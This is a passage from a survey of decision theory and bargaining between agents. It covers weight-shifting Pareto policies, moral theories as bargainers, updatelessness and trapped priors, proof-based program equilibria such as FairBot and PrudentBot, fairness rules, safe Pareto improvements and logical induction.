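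If they instead agree beforehand that a paperclip and a staple count equally, the AI will make 10^20 of whichever is easier to produce. Each designer then expects 5 × 10^19, twice as much as before, but one of them will end up with nothing. If staples turned out to be easier to produce whatever the digit was, a possibility neither designer had considered, the AI would never make any paperclips.

Uncertainty changes what the designers can trade in this bargain. Before they know the digit, a designer can give up staples in one case in return for paperclips in the other. Once they know it, only one case remains, so they can't make this trade. Bargaining early therefore allows more trades, while bargaining late protects each designer from weights based on a mistake.

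A participant applied the same choice to one person with conflicting values, who could combine them into a single weighted sum now or keep them separate until more of the relevant facts were clear. Another participant thought keeping them separate was the safer default, provided the disadvantages were small.

### Giving more weight to the better predictor

So far, both designers have assigned the same probability to each digit. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the parties have the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that fixed weights are not enough when the parties' beliefs differ.

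In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give the example of Alice and Bob, who have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about its colour.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't give both an expected 27, because the colour doesn't affect what either gets from a piece of cake. With equal weights, it always cuts the cake in half.

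The weights must therefore change as the robot makes observations. The robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it has observed, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose two people start with equal weights, and the first gave an event a probability of 0.9 while the second gave it 0.3. If the event happens, the calculation is

0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

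so the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If it doesn't happen, the products are 0.05 and 0.35, and the weights become 0.125 and 0.875. In the cake example, a red cake moves the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 20. With milder forecasts of 60% and 40%, Alice's weight would rise only to 0.6. The whole cake would score 18, and the robot would still cut it in half.

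The rule looks like Bayes' rule for a reason. If the parties can draw lots between policies, the pairs of expected utilities that they can reach form a convex set. Any Pareto-optimal policy π then maximises

w₁ × E₁(π) + w₂ × E₂(π)

for some weights w₁ and w₂. E₁ is the first party's expected utility according to its own beliefs, and E₂ is the same for the second party.

The sum above is also the expected utility of a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it lives in. With probability w₁, the world works as the first party believes and the agent should serve the first party's goals. With probability w₂, the same is true of the second party. The policy that is best for this agent is therefore also Pareto-optimal for the two parties. As the agent makes observations, it revises w₁ and w₂ by Bayes' rule, which produces the shift in weights.

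But the theorem shows only what form a good agreement takes. It does not determine the starting weights, which serve as that agent's prior. As Critch notes, a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal. The two parties still have to bargain over the weights, and each will reject weights that leave it worse off than no agreement would.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she would do better to learn from him than to bet against him. Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in return for his information. Both may have reasons to misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement.

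Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) developed the result further in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They also built a simple agent that shifts its weights in this way and studied how it behaved in a simple environment.

If the cake turns out to be red, Bob has the same complaint as the paperclip maximiser does when the digit turns out to be odd. The agreement was good for him beforehand but now leaves him with nothing. Critch and Russell say that agreements like this could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remain willing to keep them once the bets are settled. A robot that neither party can override solves this problem, but a treaty between two countries may not.

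One could apply the rule to a digit of pi by treating the finished calculation as an observation. Critch's proof doesn't cover this, because it uses ordinary probabilities, which require certainty about every logical truth. The rule would also reward whoever did more of the calculation before the agreement. A party that had mistakenly given the correct digit a probability of 0 would permanently lose all its weight.

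### Moral theories as bargainers

Critch points out that a mind with such a policy would change its goals as it learned facts about the world, which might feel to that mind like discovering the answer to a moral question. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, go in the opposite direction, from moral uncertainty to bargaining. They start with one person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and treat the theories as parties to a negotiation.

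In one of their examples, Jane wants to give away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much good when it pays for deworming as when it pays for soup kitchens. She has 40% credence in a theory that reverses these values. If she gives d% of her money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the expected value is

0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

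To maximise it, she should give everything to deworming, which scores 340. Dividing the money 60 to 40 scores 308. Kaczmarek and colleagues still find the division more attractive, and doubt that one can compare amounts of value between moral theories as this calculation requires.

They propose that Jane imagine a representative for each theory, who owns a share of her money equal to her credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or contract with each other. If any contracts would benefit both, they agree on the one with the largest Nash product. The disagreement point is what happens when each spends their own share. In Jane's case, no contract benefits both representatives, so 60% of the money goes to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

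The Nash solution doesn't depend on the scale of each side's utilities, so the representatives don't need a common unit of value. For the same reason, a theory in which Jane has almost no confidence can't determine her decision merely because it assigns enormous stakes to it.

When the choice is not about dividing resources, each representative instead gets a chance of making the decision equal to the person's credence in that representative's theory. For example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries trapped in another. A rescuer can block the first shaft and save all the giraffes, block the second and save all the canaries, or block neither and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. The rescuer gives equal credence to a theory on which all the animals count the same and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

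| Choice | All animals count equally | A canary counts a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |

Kaczmarek and colleagues give the last row as 16 and 8, which doesn't match their animal numbers but leads to the same answer. Without a contract, a coin toss decides whether to save the canaries or the giraffes, so the representatives expect 15 and 7.5. Both do better if they agree to block neither shaft.

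They must agree before the toss, because a representative who had already won the right to decide could save the canaries and get 20 instead of 18. As with the paperclip and staples maximisers, the bargain is possible because neither party knows who will be in control. Enforcement is much easier here, because the representatives are imaginary and the rescuer makes the final choice.

In this approach, credences determine the disagreement point, and the Nash product then selects an agreement. The attempt to treat "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" as bargainers in the opening case lacked a disagreement point. If each bargainer has an equal chance of choosing A's action, that point is (6.5, 3). Any change in the chances of the two actions that helps one bargainer hurts the other, so they make no contract. A would then return 1 or 2 at random, which is worth slightly less than always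 returning 1.

Kaczmarek and colleagues don't suggest using their method for empirical uncertainty, which they argue is different because one can usually measure all the possible results on the same scale. This is true of the opening case, where every payoff is a utility of the same agent. Bargaining leaves out how the payoffs in the even case compare with those in the odd case, which is the information A should use.

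Anyone using their method must also choose how many decisions to bargain over at once. In a case by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate money to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She thinks a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory are equally likely to be right, and they disagree about both choices. The donation is much more important under the utilitarian theory, while not killing is much more important under the common-sense theory.

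Suppose each theory assigns 10 points to its more important choice and 1 to the other. If the representatives bargain over each choice separately, neither has anything to trade, so they settle both by coin toss and each expects 5.5 points. If they bargain over both choices together, each can concede the less important one. Jenny then lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, and each representative gets 10 points.

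Greaves and Cotton-Barratt thought it would be arbitrary to bargain over any set of decisions smaller than a plan for Jenny's whole life. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the bargain should cover the plans she can decide on now. She can easily decide on both of these actions together, but not on everything she will do for the rest of her life. This limit is sensible for a person, but it means someone better able to plan may reach different moral conclusions from the same credences.

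### What updatelessness leaves unsolved

Early agreements often promise more than late ones. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto argues against the hope that this would lead highly capable agents to avoid conflict by following the policies that looked best before they learned which side they were on. Soto accepts that an agent that only wants to maximise expected value according to its prior should be updateless. But such an agent also keeps acting on the prior's mistakes.

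Suppose two agents are dividing 10 dollars, and each starts out 90% sure that the other will give in to a firm demand for 7. Never backing down has an expected value of 6.30 dollars, which looks better than a certain 5. When they meet, both demand 7 and get nothing. Either could get 3 dollars by backing down after seeing that the other won't, but each chose its policy partly because opponents might exploit an agent willing to back down. Soto calls such a starting belief a trapped prior, because the agent's policy prevents it from using evidence that the belief was wrong.

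Agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies, just as they may disagree about what division is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be capable enough to coordinate on a Pareto-optimal result. Soto knows of no convincing argument that their beliefs or ideas of fairness would become similar enough for this.

A reader of Soto's essay proposed a compromise: an agent that is updateless about what it observes but not about what it calculates. It would pay in counterfactual mugging when the outcome depends on a coin but refuse when it depends on a digit of pi, and it would keep the universe in Dai's example. It would also never have a reason to avoid thinking, which would limit the race to make commitments before learning what others will do. The reader accepted that the agent would lose some value when a deal depends on logical facts, but thought these cases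 would be rare and the agent could sometimes commit itself in advance.

Soto doubted that one can always separate calculation from observation. For instance, reading a digit of pi from a calculator's screen seems to involve both. Soto also thought that bargaining might often produce situations like logical counterfactual mugging, because other agents could still gain by committing before they finished calculating. An agent that wants to make a useful commitment in advance has to choose it when it knows very little, so it may choose badly.

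Another reader thought that trapped priors were a sign of poor reasoning and that a well-designed updateless agent would avoid them. Soto replied that no prior can anticipate everything in a complicated world, especially one that contains other agents. An agent could allow for the possibility that its prior is incomplete, but it can't keep extending the prior in this way forever, and Soto expected it to stop long before it knew enough to commit itself permanently.

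The people in this exchange had no measurements of how often such conflicts would occur, so the reader's compromise may work well in practice. But the bargain between moral theories assumes that one person sets the shares, as Soto's objection shows. Jane can assign each representative a share of her money because all the credences are hers, whereas two separate agents have nobody to assign their shares, and each may have a prior on which it deserves the larger one.

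## 2010 to 2026: agents that read each other's programs

Soto's two agents end up with nothing because each has to guess what the other will do. If each could read the other's code, it could look for a proof of what the other will return. From 2010 onward, researchers found programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they find such proofs, even with limited time to search. But the same method can enforce any division of 10 dollars, so the players still need another way to choose one.

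### Recognising a copy

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and returns a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the background section, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

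The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot. They trace it to work by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee in the 1980s and by Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced program equilibrium in 2004.

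CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two CliqueBots will both defect if one has an added comment in its code, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

A program could instead run its opponent and copy the resulting move. But when two such programs play each other, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever returns a move.

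### Cooperating because of a proof

Slepnev proposed a solution in *AI cooperation in practice*, which he posted in 2010, before his utility-maximising agent. Each of two programs has its own code and the other's. It searches all proofs up to an enormous length for one showing that both programs return the same move. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

Slepnev argued that the two programs cooperate, although he warned that he had studied the subject for only four days and might be wrong. In the proofs he posted on the forum's wiki under the name Cousin it, he kept track of how long each step could be. The argument holds even if the programs use different proof systems and different limits, as long as both systems are strong enough.

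Barasz and colleagues study a simpler program, FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose two FairBots meet. Let P be the statement that the first cooperates and Q the statement that the second does. Their code implies

□P → Q and □Q → P

where the box again means "it is provable that". If Peano arithmetic proves "P and Q", it also proves each statement separately, so both FairBots cooperate. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning about their code, so it proves

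□(P and Q) → (P and Q)

By Löb's theorem, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* reports an equivalent definition of a fair player that makes the proof elementary.

The two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each defects only when there is no proof that the other cooperates, and Löb's theorem ensures that the proof exists. Most people expect the two programs to wait for each other until both give up, and mutual defection does seem just as consistent with a policy of cooperating with cooperators. Critch writes that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of the question of what the two programs do, and none of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

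This also explains why FairBot succeeds where the attempt to make two utility maximisers cooperate failed. Predicting that FairBot will cooperate only requires showing that a certain proof exists, whereas predicting that a maximiser will cooperate requires proving that it will find no proof of a higher utility for defecting, which in turn requires a proof of consistency.

If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains in an appendix that this also makes a pair of FairBots an equilibrium. A player who switches to a program that defects gets 1 instead of 2, because the other player's FairBot no longer finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it defects too.

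Readers of Slepnev's post tested his program against a "Defection Rock", which always defects. One reader argued that the program could not respond consistently. If it defects, the two moves match, so it should find a proof of this and cooperate, but then the moves no longer match. The reply was that the program does defect, but the argument for this assumes that its proof checker makes no mistakes. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the program can't prove that assumption, so it can't use the argument to show that the moves match.

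FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems, as long as both systems contain a common part in which the argument works. For example, one FairBot could use Peano arithmetic with the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and the other could use it with the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The two systems contradict each other, but the programs still cooperate.

### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

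FairBot gets only 2 against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault, because many things could be described as unconditional cooperators. In their example, a person with a cold must decide whether to stay at home. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody would cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

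PrudentBot avoids this fault. It cooperates with an opponent if both of these conditions hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

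The second test needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, since doing so would prove its own consistency, but it can with the extra axiom.

PrudentBot also has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program's move depends only on what Peano arithmetic can prove about its opponent's move against it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return. Peano arithmetic then proves the same thing about FairBot's move as about CooperateBot's, so the program must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

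PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against it while PrudentBot gets 1. A program can reward or punish any feature of another program's behaviour, so no single program can do best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues hoped for a narrower definition of optimality that excluded such artificial opponents, but had not found one.

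### Cooperating within a proof limit

These versions of FairBot and PrudentBot can use proofs of any length, so no computer can run them. Critch's theorem covers programs that limit proof length. FairBot_k checks only proofs of up to k characters, and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate.

Write □_n P for "P has a proof of at most n characters". Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k. Suppose F proves, for every k, that

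□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

where f(k) is the proof length allowed for each k. If f grows fast enough, there is some threshold above which F proves p(k) for every k.

How fast f must grow depends on how hard it is for F to reason about proofs. Let E(n) be a length sufficient to prove that a given proof of n characters exists. Then f(k) must grow faster than E applied to any multiple of log k. Critch expects E(n) to grow in proportion to n in a well-designed theorem prover, so f(k) would only need to grow faster than log k. FairBot_k searches proofs up to length k, so it easily meets this condition.

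The proof works by choosing an intermediate length, g, which is much larger than log k but much smaller than k. Logicians have a standard technique for constructing statements that refer to themselves. Critch uses it to obtain a statement S that F proves equivalent to

"If S has a proof of at most g characters, then the two FairBots cooperate."

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof of at most g characters.
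2. With a few more characters, F can turn this into a proof of the conditional that S is equivalent to.
3. F can also prove, in at most E(g) characters, that S has a proof of at most g characters.
4. Together, these give a proof that the FairBots cooperate. If it is no longer than k characters, the FairBots find it and do cooperate.
5. So if S has a proof of at most g characters, the FairBots cooperate. This is equivalent to S, so F has now proved S.
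6. The length of this proof of S grows only with log k, because k enters the proof only as a written number. For large enough k, the proof is shorter than g, so the FairBots cooperate.

The proof limit must therefore leave room for both the proof of S and a proof that that proof exists. If the proof of S took 1,000 characters and proving its existence took ten times as many, a limit somewhat above 11,000 would be enough. With a much smaller limit, both FairBots might find no proof and defect.

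Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. The limit on proof length includes an allowance that increases with the length of the opponent's code, since a proof about a long program may have to be long. If E(n) is proportional to n, an allowance of seven times the square of the code's length is sufficient, which is 7 million characters for an opponent of 1,000 characters. Any two kinds of fair program cooperate with each other once their basic limits are high enough, even if their limits differ.

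Critch argues that this poses a problem for causal decision theory. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time, neither printed move affects the other, so causal reasoning favours defection. But no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so the extra gain expected from defecting is unavailable. A journal version of Critch's paper appeared in 2019.

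Finding the proof by trying every possible proof is still far beyond any computer. One estimate in the discussion of Slepnev's post was that the proof might have a length of about 10,000, which would mean checking roughly 2^10,000 candidates. A reader guessed that a home computer could search proofs up to length 50, all the computers in the world up to 100, and a computer the size of the universe up to 500.

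The programs could try cleverer methods first and use the full search only if those failed. Neither would have to prove that the other's methods were reliable, because the other program would either cooperate or begin its full search, whatever those methods did. This could make cooperation much faster, but a program would still have to complete the full search before defecting against a program that always defects. If it could give up early, the proof that it cooperates with its copy might no longer work.

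### Running the other program

Simulation can take much less computation than proof search if the programs have some way to stop. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one program cooperates immediately, and every program before it copies this move. Both players therefore always cooperate. With ε at 5%, an average of 20 programs run before the chain ends.

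An opponent that cooperates with probability p meets cooperation with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, its expected payoff is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If ε is below ½, the opponent's expected payoff increases with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. At ε = 5%, an unconditional defector gets only 1.1. The grounded program runs faster, but it is somewhat less secure because it occasionally cooperates with a defector.

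*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) addresses whether a grounded FairBot and a proof-based one can also cooperate. They can if the proof-based program cooperates whenever it can prove that the grounded one is certain to cooperate. If such a proof exists, the proof-based program cooperates, and the grounded program then does too, whether it acts immediately or copies. So if the grounded program's cooperation is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists.

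Programs in actual tournaments can be much cruder. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, recalls an open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on Manifold, a prediction-market site. Many entrants cooperated if the opponent's code contained a piece of text that by itself would mean "I will cooperate with you", and defected otherwise. Filan doubts that this approach quite makes sense, and a defector could presumably include the text in code that has no effect. He still thinks such tricks could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation.

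### Where bargaining returns

A person has to decide which outcome each of these programs will try to reach. Mutual cooperation is an obvious choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there is no such obvious choice when two programs divide 10 dollars.

Suppose the first program demands 7 if it proves that the second demands 3, and otherwise demands 10. The second demands 3 if it proves that the first demands 7, and otherwise demands 10. By the same argument as for two FairBots, both programs find their proofs and divide the money 7 to 3. The argument also works for a split of 5 and 5, or of 9.99 and 0.01.

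Now suppose the designer of the second program aims for an equal split. The program demands 5 if it proves that the first demands 5, and otherwise demands 10. The first program never demands 5 and the second never demands 3, so neither finds the proof it needs. Both demand 10 and get nothing, although each designer would have preferred either division.

Giving each program a list of acceptable divisions would help, but the outcome would depend on the lists. If one program accepts anything from 3 dollars up and the other accepts nothing below 7, they can agree only on 3 dollars for the first and 7 for the second. Each designer therefore has a reason to write a shorter list, as long as the other doesn't.

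Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibrium. Game theorists use that name for results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. In his theorem, any pair of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if the players could produce it with some moves, including random ones, and it gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee themselves whatever the other did.

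CliqueBot's method shows why. For the 10 dollars, both players can submit this program:

```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    demand 7 as the first player, or 3 as the second
otherwise:
    demand 10
```

A player who submits anything else gets nothing, so neither has a reason to change. Replacing 7 and 3 with any other division of the 10 dollars gives another equilibrium.

The same is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players submit a program that defects against every program except its copy. Against its copy, it always cooperates as the first player and cooperates 60% of the time as the second. The first player's expected payoff is 1.2, and the second's is 2.4. The first player would prefer equal cooperation, but would get at most 1 by switching programs alone. Even this game therefore contains a bargaining problem, which people usually avoid by assuming that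 the players will treat each other equally.

Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that in other games, programs like FairBot and PrudentBot leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem and don't help solve it. They also expected that using probabilities instead of proofs would introduce all the difficulties of bargaining, because the programs could then randomise.

This supports part of the 2010 conjecture, since agents that act on probabilities would have to face both problems at once. But it is also evidence against the hope that one solution will cover both. FairBot solves the problem of trust as well as one could ask in this setting, but the players still have to decide how to divide the money.

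### Responding to an unfair demand

Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 how a program that already has an idea of fairness might deal with one that disagrees. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, two programs play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 per round, or 12 over the four rounds. If both defect, each gets 2 per round, or 8 in total. If only one defects in a round, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

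Suppose one program offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the other program always cooperates. The program that accepts would get 9, instead of the 12 it would get if both always cooperated, and the program making the offer would get 14. Accepting is better than refusing and getting 8, but if a program accepts such offers, anyone who reads its code has a reason to make them.

Always refusing unfair deals can also be wasteful, because two programs may disagree about what is fair without either trying to exploit the other. For example, the first program might consider 12 each fair, while the second considers 11 for the first and 13 for itself fair. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. The first program should therefore refuse 11 for itself and 13 for the second, but it can accept 10 for itself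 and 11 for the second, because the second would have received 12 by agreeing to an equal split.

In practice, each program could use a list of deals that get progressively worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), where the first number is its own payoff. The two programs might then find an acceptable deal between perfect cooperation and complete failure. The payoffs must account for the other side's alternatives. For example, selling a buyer half as many goods at an unfair price doesn't deter the buyer if they can get the other half from another seller.

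Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives a version of this idea in which the responder accepts low offers only some of the time. One player proposes a division of 10 dollars, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder who thinks 5 dollars is fair accepts any offer of at least 5. A lower offer, q, gets accepted with probability

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

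The proposer's expected gain is this probability multiplied by 10 − q.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 |

If the exponent were exactly 1, the proposer would expect 5 dollars from any offer up to 5. Raising the exponent slightly makes every offer below 5 a little worse for the proposer, so a selfish proposer who knows the rule offers 5. A proposer who sincerely believes in keeping 6 still reaches agreement 83% of the time. A responder who rejected every offer below 5 would also deter exploitation, but would lose every deal with the proposer who keeps 6.

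The rule works only if the proposer can predict it, so access to the responder's code matters. The rule also becomes expensive for a responder who meets many proposers with sincere but different ideas of fairness. Such a responder receives an average of 3.33 dollars instead of 4 from each offer of 4 dollars, and the loss is worthwhile only if it deters enough people from making low offers deliberately.

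Arbital applies similar reasoning to threats. In its example, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can also launch nuclear weapons, which gives both players −100. If one player threatens to launch unless the other accepts exploitation, the threatened player could cooperate 98.8% of the time and launch 1.2% of the time. The exploiter, who hoped for 3, then expects 0.988 × 3 − 0.012 × 100, or about 1.76, which is less than the 2 available from mutual cooperation. But the threatened player expects −1.2. If other players are easier to blackmail, such a small deterrent may not stop the attempt.

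Neither proposal explains why 5 dollars is fair. Yudkowsky's post assumes a "magical" solution that gives the fair result, and a reader pointed out that there is no natural way to compare the two sides' utilities. Arbital suggests that a shared idea of fairness could sustain itself, because players don't gain by claiming more than others think they deserve. But if both players considered a split of 7 and 3 dollars fair, the same rule would sustain that split too.

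### Deals that leave some money unclaimed

A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post proposed a less wasteful compromise, in which each player gets the share that the other considers fair for them. If the first player thinks 12 each is fair and the second thinks 11 for the first and 13 for the second is fair, the first gets 11 and the second gets 12. Both do better than they would with 10 and 11.

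But neither player's own payoff now depends on how much they think the other deserves, so a player could threaten to reduce the other's share, or reduce it out of spite, without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a player who insists on unfair terms lowers their own payoff, though sometimes only slightly. Other participants noticed that if both players chose their lists of acceptable deals carefully, the result could come arbitrarily close to 11 and 12 while preserving some of this incentive to be fair.

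Scott Garrabrant generalised Yudkowsky's idea in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). Each player has a utility function and a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which the player does not feel exploited. The players can look for outcomes in everyone's fair set, even if they don't agree on a single fair outcome.

Suppose the first player wants an equal division of the 10 dollars and considers an outcome fair if the first player gets at least 5 or the second gets at most 5. The second player wants 6 and considers an outcome fair if the second player gets at least 6 or the first gets at most 4. The best outcome that both consider fair gives 4 dollars to the first player and 5 to the second. One dollar remains unclaimed because giving it to either player would make the outcome unfair by the other's standard.

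Abram Demski has suggested that this sort of bargaining may be a starting point for a "non-Bayesian" decision theory. A common argument for maximising expected utility is that an agent that doesn't do so will miss Pareto improvements, changes that make some party better off and nobody worse off. In the earlier work by Harsanyi and Critch, for example, policies that miss no such improvement maximise a weighted sum of expected utilities. One can make a similar argument about a single agent by treating each situation it might face as a separate party.

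Nonexploited bargaining shows why agents might sometimes refuse a Pareto improvement. Moving from (4, 5) to (4, 6) would help the second player without hurting the first, but it would reward the second for demanding more. If an agent had a similar reason to refuse improvements among its own possible situations, this argument for maximising expected utility would fail.

This idea is interesting but not yet a decision theory. In the opening case, "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" have no strategies and can't exploit A, so it is hard to see what A would gain by leaving utility unclaimed. The idea is more plausible when an agent must decide whether to keep deals across situations in which other agents respond to its policy. Demski also wasn't sure that Garrabrant's related criticism of Pareto arguments made sense.

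### Races to commit, and safer failures

Fairness rules work only if the players do not commit themselves first. Arbital describes a proposer and a responder who would each like to resemble a rock, the proposer's with "Offer $1" written on it and the responder's with "Reject all under $9". Either player would gain by committing if the other could still adapt. If both commit, the responder rejects the $1 offer and neither gets anything.

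In a commitment race, each agent has a reason to commit before its opponent does, but the earlier it commits, the less it knows about what the opponent will do. Letting programs read each other's code doesn't remove this problem, because the designers have to choose the programs before the programs can read each other, so the designers face the same problem.

Even if some conflicts are unavoidable, the players may be able to make them less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer consider people who let representatives play a game for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves nobody worse off, whatever the representatives would originally have done.

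For example, suppose each representative can demand either 3 or 7 dollars, and if both demand 7, neither gets anything. Their employers could tell them to negotiate exactly as before but give each side 3 dollars if both demand 7. Every other result stays the same, so neither employer can end up worse off. The employers don't have to agree on who should get 7 or estimate how likely a conflict is.

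This fails if the representatives make bolder demands when conflict becomes less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore study instructions that preserve the structure of the original game. They assume that a representative never chooses an action when another would be better whatever the opponent did. They also assume that representatives play equivalent games, such as games that differ only in the names of the actions, in equivalent ways. Under these assumptions, the employers can compare the results without knowing how the representatives choose.

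*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) removes the representatives and lets each player choose a program according to their own beliefs. A program can first compute the default outcome. If that outcome is wasteful and the other program is also written to renegotiate, the two can switch to an outcome that is better for both players. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that can do this.

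They also prove that each player will accept renegotiation at least up to the lowest payoff that player would receive in any efficient outcome. With demands of 3 and 7, the efficient outcomes are (7, 3) and (3, 7), so each player is sure to get at least 3. No safe Pareto improvement can guarantee more than this minimum.

The guarantee is much weaker when the players can divide the 10 dollars in any way. One efficient outcome gives everything to the first player and another gives everything to the second, so each player's guaranteed minimum is 0. Renegotiation might still help after a failed demand, but the players would again have to agree on how to divide the money.

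## 2016 to 2026: acting on estimates that are never proved

In 2010, Dai's decision theory needed a module that could assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and nobody knew how to build one. Logical induction, published in 2016, supplies such probabilities in principle, but an agent that acts on them can still choose badly. A theory from 2023 avoids much of this problem by evaluating methods of choosing by their results. It works well for a single agent, but two agents that satisfy it can settle on almost any division of a gain.

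### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as market prices. Each statement φ in a formal language has a share that pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the price on day n is 75 cents, written P_n(φ) = 0.75, the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75% that day and must buy or sell shares at that price.

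Meanwhile, a deductive process slowly proves theorems. By day n, for example, it might have proved every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Good prices should rise for statements before the process proves them and fall for statements before it refutes them.

A trader is a program for profiting from bad prices. It reads the prices and produces its orders for day n in time polynomial in n, so its running time can grow from day to day, but not exponentially. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most 10 dollars, and it gains 50 cents every day after that.

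A trader may hold shares in statements that nobody has settled yet, so the general definition considers, on each day, every way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Under each labelling, the trader's cash and shares have a definite value. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and labellings, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets it.

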